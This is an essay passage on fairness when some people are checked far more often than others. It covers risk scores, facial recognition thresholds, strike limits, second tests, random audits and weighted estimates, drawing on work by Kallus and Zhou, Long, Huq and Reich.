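Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, point out that developers usually measure error rates on people already selected for checks. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 innocent people whose behaviour looks equally suspicious to the software. Police have stopped the 100 most suspicious-looking people in the first group and the 400 most suspicious-looking in the second. The developer equalises the error rates by setting the software to flag the top 20% of those stopped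 in each group, which is 20 people in the first and 80 in the second. If the force then runs the software on everybody, those settings wrongly flag 2% of the first group and 8% of the second.

A single threshold would have flagged 20 people in each group. But an auditor with only the stop records would have seen error rates of 20% and 5%, and concluded that the software was biased against the group police had mostly left alone. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, adjusting software in this way harms the same group that the earlier decisions harmed. They demonstrate the effect with records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy.

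Defenders of equal error rates can reply that the sample is at fault, and that the standard works if developers measure it on the whole population. That answers Kallus and Zhou's objection but not the courier's case, because the courier and the pensioner have the same error rate per check on any sample. The remaining defence is that where to put cameras, or whose messages to scan, is a separate decision that deserves its own scrutiny. This is reasonable if the scrutiny takes place, but in the High Court case over London's cameras, the claimants barely raised the question of where to put them.

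### One threshold for everyone

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. His main example is a teacher marking essays from two classes. The stronger class has 20 essays that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the weaker class has 10 and 20. In both classes, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the stronger class, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in the weaker class, of which 4 are wrong. So 10% of the essays that deserve an A in the stronger class get a B, compared with 40% in the weaker class.

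A student in the weaker class who wrongly got a B was unlucky, but has no reason to prefer the other class, because the teacher would have marked the same essay the same way there. Long concludes that if an inequality gives people no reason to prefer being in the other group, it gives them no grounds to complain of unfair procedure. Making the two rates equal would require marking one class more generously than the other.

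The argument began with COMPAS, software that scores how likely an arrested person is to be rearrested. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, it rated 44.9% of Black and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. But a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. As explained earlier, scores calibrated in this way conflict with equal error rates when the groups' true rates differ. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proved that the conflict remains even with a weaker requirement than calibration.

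Long would settle the matter by comparing the harm each kind of mistake does. If acting against an innocent person does harm c, and missing a real case does harm d, the operator should act when the chance that the person is a real case exceeds a threshold of c / (c + d). If missing a real case is nine times as bad as acting against an innocent person, the threshold is 10%. If acting against an innocent person does twice as much harm in one group, that group's threshold should be 2 / (2 + 9), or about 18%.

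In *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues take a similar view of checks that benefit the people checked. On average, American patients gain from a diabetes test if their risk of having the disease is above about 1.5%. Estimated risk exceeds that level for 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. To test the same share of each group, doctors would have to test white patients whose risk was only 1% and turn away Asian patients whose risk was 2%, so some people in both groups would be worse off. Equalising the share of diabetics whom the screening misses would have much the same effect.

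The value of calibration depends on the outcome that the score predicts. COMPAS predicts rearrest, and if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a calibrated forecast of arrests will overstate Black defendants' risk of offending. Long accepts this as a reason to correct the scores, but argues that correcting them will not necessarily make the false positive rates equal.

Long's test gives a different result for exposure. The student had no reason to want to change classes, but an innocent courier has good reason to want to be checked as rarely as the pensioner. Long's argument therefore neither excuses unequal exposure nor proves it unfair. Long also accepts that false positives may do more harm in a community that already has many, which would justify a higher threshold there.

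By his standard, a rule that gives everybody three strikes is also miscalibrated, because three flags are fairly good evidence against a pensioner but almost none against a courier.

### The net burden on a group

In *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), the law professor Aziz Huq thinks a policy should be judged by whether it harms a racial minority more than it benefits that minority, rather than by its false positive rate. Justified arrests count as a harm along with mistaken ones, because they too take parents from their children and strengthen the public association between race and crime. Reductions in crime count as a benefit, which Huq expects to go largely to the group being policed, since most violent crime in the United States is between people of the same race.

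In a hypothetical example of the test, police stop 1,000 people in a minority neighbourhood and find 20 guns. Each stop does one unit of harm to the neighbourhood and each gun found prevents 40, so the neighbourhood bears 1,000 units of harm for 800 of benefit. If police stopped only the 500 people with the highest risk, they would find 18 guns, with 500 units of harm and 720 of benefit. The other 500 stops find only two guns, so they do 500 units of harm for 80 of benefit, whatever the error rates for each race.

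Huq also counts the harm that police action does to suspects' families and neighbours, which he argues is greater for Black Americans. For murder or armed robbery, this harm hardly changes the overall balance, so using the same risk threshold for everyone is fair. For minor offences, it may be as great as the harm from the crime, which would justify requiring a higher risk before police act against Black suspects.

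The test needs data that hardly anyone collects. Huq says current risk tools estimate the benefits of coercion but do not measure its costs, and he calls measuring the wider harm a massive task. A threshold that depended on race would also face the strictest form of review in US courts and probably fail it. He regards this as a fault in the law.

A group's total can also hide harm that falls on only a few of its members. A policy may bring a neighbourhood more safety than harm even though a few innocent couriers bear nearly all the harm. Huq recognises in a footnote that benefiting some members at the expense of others may matter morally, but doubts that it is a question of racial equity. He may be right, but the couriers are still owed a justification beyond the group's net benefit.

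Huq's approach is most useful when the benefit of the scrutiny is in doubt. If Chicago's gunshot sensors did not reduce shootings, they did little for residents of the districts that had all the false alarms, however accurate the alerts were.

### Equal exposure

Pollanen argues that only equal exposure can make such systems fair. In his model, the disparity comes from how much data the operator collects about each group, before the software makes any decision. The usual remedies leave this cause in place because they adjust how the software handles data. He concedes that a higher threshold for the more heavily watched group might equalise false alerts, but says this would only make the unequal surveillance part of the rules.

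An operator could meet his standard without helping anyone. If the platform checked the pensioner 400 times a year too, both would have a 32% chance of wrongful suspension. Checking everyone less would expose innocent people to fewer errors, but checks sometimes protect them. Equal patrols in two areas would give people in the more dangerous one less protection per crime, and equal diabetes testing would leave some high-risk patients untreated.

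Pollanen's model doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that everyone is innocent and so any alert is false. Equal exposure makes the most sense where nearly everyone checked is innocent, as with commuters who walk past a face-scanning camera every morning.

A flag can also bring help. The legal scholar Mayson argues that courts and police should respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever they can. For example, a court could use risk scores to offer free rides to court to people who might miss a court date, a group that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues looked at. In the United States, missing a court date can lead to arrest and days in jail.

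In one simulation, a fixed budget for rides gets 730 more people to court if the rides go wherever they do the most good. Black residents, who live farther away, then receive about 30% of the rides. If they receive half, the gain falls to 710. Of 144 Americans shown trade-offs like this, only 19% chose the option that kept the most people out of jail. Most would give up some efficiency for a more even distribution, which suggests that many people care about how benefits are shared as well as their total, and they may feel the same way about burdens.

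### Second tests and stricter settings

The table compares three corrections, assuming errors are independent. An innocent pensioner has 100 checks a year and an innocent courier has 400. A dishonest courier also breaks the rules five times a year, and each offence has a 90% chance of raising a flag. The platform suspends anyone with three flags, except where noted in the table. The second test confirms 5% of false flags and 90% of true ones. Under the cap, the platform checks a random half of each courier's actions.

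| Correction | Pensioner: any false flag | Courier: any false flag | Pensioner: wrongly suspended | Courier: wrongly suspended | Dishonest courier: suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 87% | 1.4% | 32% | 99.9% |
| Second test of each flag | 2.5% | 9.5% | under 0.001% | 0.015% | 95% |
| Six strikes for couriers | 39% | 87% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Cap of 200 checks | 39% | 63% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 68% |

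The second test helps innocent people the most and adds the fewest missed offenders. It cuts the gap between the pensioner's and the courier's chances of a false flag from 48 percentage points to 7, but raises the ratio between those chances from 2.2 to 3.9. The ratio for wrongful suspension rises from 23 to about 60. Only about 1 in 6,500 innocent couriers would now lose an account, but an auditor who looked only at ratios would call the test a failure.

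These results depend on the second test making different mistakes from the first. Many second tests make the same mistakes, as AI-text detectors often do. A second test can also let more real cases through, as it did in Claude Code. Second tests do much less good when they come too late, as when a laboratory test clears a mother of drug use after the hospital has already reported the family.

British police briefly tried a different correction, a stricter setting for everyone. When officers search the Police National Database with a photograph, the software returns a list of similar faces, and operators can set a threshold for how similar a face must be to appear on it (NPL, 2025). After tests found bias in the results, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. According to Wilding and Boffey, the share of searches that produced a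 possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the next month.

The two percentages do not show how many of the lost matches were correct, so the police may have lost fewer useful leads than the figures suggest. But the forces noticed the lost leads at once, while the innocent people who benefited would never know they had been left off a list. The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold forces now use. The Home Office relied instead on buying a more accurate algorithm, and asked the police inspectorate and the forensic science regulator to review how forces use the technology (Eastern Eye).

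### More strikes for people with more checks

Requiring six flags from couriers and three from pensioners nearly equalises their rates of wrongful suspension, at 1.6% and 1.4%. It also makes a suspension about equally strong evidence of an offence in both groups. In the earlier example, 38% of suspended couriers would now be real offenders, up from 3%, compared with 42% of suspended pensioners. Pollanen's claim that adjusting thresholds cannot remove the disparity therefore holds only when everyone faces the same threshold. But he is right that the underlying inequality remains, because couriers are still checked four times as often and still get four times as many false flags.

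The number of flags that triggers a suspension should rise more slowly than the number of checks. Someone with 1,000 checks a year needs a threshold of about 11 flags, less than four times the pensioner's, to have a similar risk of wrongful suspension. A simpler rule would suspend anyone with flags on 3% of their checks, but it would be too lenient with heavy users. A courier would need 12 flags to be suspended, which an innocent courier would get by chance about once in a million years.

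The correction also lets more offenders escape. The dishonest courier's chance of suspension drops from almost 100% to 73%. Five offences can raise at most five true flags, so this courier reaches the limit only if there is also at least one false flag. Offenders could also send hundreds of harmless messages to raise their limit. An operator could make this harder by basing the limit on a person's past use, or by counting only activity that is difficult to fake.

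An extra allowance for exposure does not mention race, so it should avoid much of the legal difficulty that Huq describes. He suggests in passing that varying the threshold by something other than race, such as income, might achieve much the same result. However, the case for higher strike limits rests on arithmetic and has not been tested in the systems described earlier. Claude Code, for example, stops an agent after 20 blocks in total, however long it works.

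In *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, Reich (2021) proposes gathering better information about a disadvantaged group instead of changing its threshold. When a lender knows little about applicants, their scores cluster around their group's average. Suppose the average ability to repay is 40 in one group and 60 in the other, and the lender's data capture half of the variation within each group. An applicant whose true ability is 70 will score about 55 in the first group and 65 in the second, so a cutoff of 60 will exclude the applicant only in the first group. If the lender collects data that capture 90% of the variation in that group, the same applicant will score about 67, which is above the cutoff.

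Reich compared this approach with lower cutoffs for the disadvantaged group, using US census data on household finances. In selective lending, better information could help more creditworthy people get loans and also increase the lender's return. In surveillance, however, collecting more data about a group usually means checking its members more. An operator can avoid this by gathering better evidence only about people the system has already flagged, as a good second test does.

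### Random checks and weighted findings

None of those corrections shows whether an operator is looking in the right places. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom seem nervous, which officers notice but do not write down. In both groups, 30% of the nervous people and 2% of the rest carry drugs, so each group has 48 carriers. If police stop everyone in the first group but only the nervous people in the second, they find drugs in 4.8% of stops in the first group and 30% in the second. Analysts who took the records at face value would think drugs were about six times as common in the second group.

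*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) makes the general point that records of people whom police selected cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or was created by the selection. Random checks can show this, because they don't depend on nervousness or anything else an officer sees. If police stopped 500 people at random from each group, they would find about 24 carriers in each.

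Getting that knowledge would mean more wasted stops. A force that makes 1,000 stops a year, all of nervous people, finds 300 carriers. If it makes 100 of those stops at random instead, it finds about 275, and about 95 of the 100 people stopped at random are innocent. Random checks therefore add to the burden on innocent people, although the burden of the random stops is spread evenly.

Several organisations have used random or universal checks with good results. Random tax audits let researchers show that underpayment did not explain why the US tax agency audited Black claimants more often. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients a doctor had diagnosed with diabetes. It underestimated the risk of diabetes for every racial group, and most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably in part because they had less access to doctors. The researchers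 found the error because a national health survey had tested the blood of everyone it covered, and they could then use those tests to train a better model.

An operator that cannot add random checks can weight its findings by how often it looked. If officers visit one street on 90% of days and find nine crimes, and visit another on 10% of days and find one, dividing each count by the share of days visited gives an estimate of ten crimes on each street. Statisticians have used this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since 1952. The urn correction for patrols achieves the same thing by discarding some of the findings from heavily patrolled places.

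A single find in the rarely visited street counts as ten, so one lucky or unlucky day can change the estimate a lot, and a street that no officer visits gives no information. Kallus and Zhou extend the method to people by giving more weight to those who resemble the ones left out of the records, which requires separate data on the whole population. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the ordinary fairness adjustment set a stricter threshold for the disadvantaged group than was necessary, and weighting the data reduced the excess. The evidence for both versions comes from simulations and past records, so it does not show how well they would work in daily use at a police force or a bank.

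### Remembering, capping and publishing

Higher strike limits do little for a person whose face or name the software regularly confuses with someone else's. The easily mismatched courier in the earlier example gets about 80 false flags a year and would exceed any reasonable limit within weeks. Such people need the operator to record each mistaken match it clears and not flag them for it again. The courier would then get roughly one false flag for each lookalike on the list.

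Remembering earlier results can reduce false alarms. In mammography, doctors who had a woman's earlier images were less likely to recall her by mistake. But this requires keeping records, which can itself be harmful. London's police delete the face data of passers-by who don't match anyone, and could not recognise a previously cleared person without storing that person's face. Raising the match threshold for the one watchlist photograph that causes the false matches avoids storing the face, but makes the wanted person harder to find. Clearances should also expire, because someone who was innocent last year may not be this year.

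A cap that halves the courier's checks also halves the expected number of false flags and cuts the risk of wrongful suspension from 32% to 8.0%. In the table, the cap leads to more wrongful suspensions and more missed offenders than the six-strike rule, but it is the only one of the three corrections that reduces how often people are checked. It suits checks that do harm even when they find nothing, such as street searches.

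Some evidence on the effects of checking less comes from medicine. Mammograms every other year led to fewer false recalls than yearly ones. When Koreans had fewer thyroid scans, diagnoses fell sharply, while deaths in the general population kept falling for at least some time. These results suggest that the extra checks often did little good, but they may not apply to checks for deliberate acts or for things more dangerous than a slow-growing tumour.

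Publishing denominators lets outsiders work out which of the other corrections a system needs, though it protects nobody directly. The average number of checks per person is not enough. If everyone in a district has 100 checks a year, a three-strikes rule wrongly suspends 1.4% of innocent people. If a tenth of the residents have 1,000 checks each and the rest have none, the average is the same but the rule wrongly suspends almost 9%. An operator should therefore publish how its checks are spread across people, the number of flags, and what later happened to those flags.

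Websites and AI companies could produce these figures from their logs. Police who use cameras would find it harder, because counting repeat scans of one person means recognising that person every time. They could instead ask a sample of local residents how often they pass the cameras.

More complete figures may already have had some effect on tax enforcement. The IRS promised to cut back its mail audits of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a credit for low-income workers. Most of the racial disparity in audits arose among these claimants.
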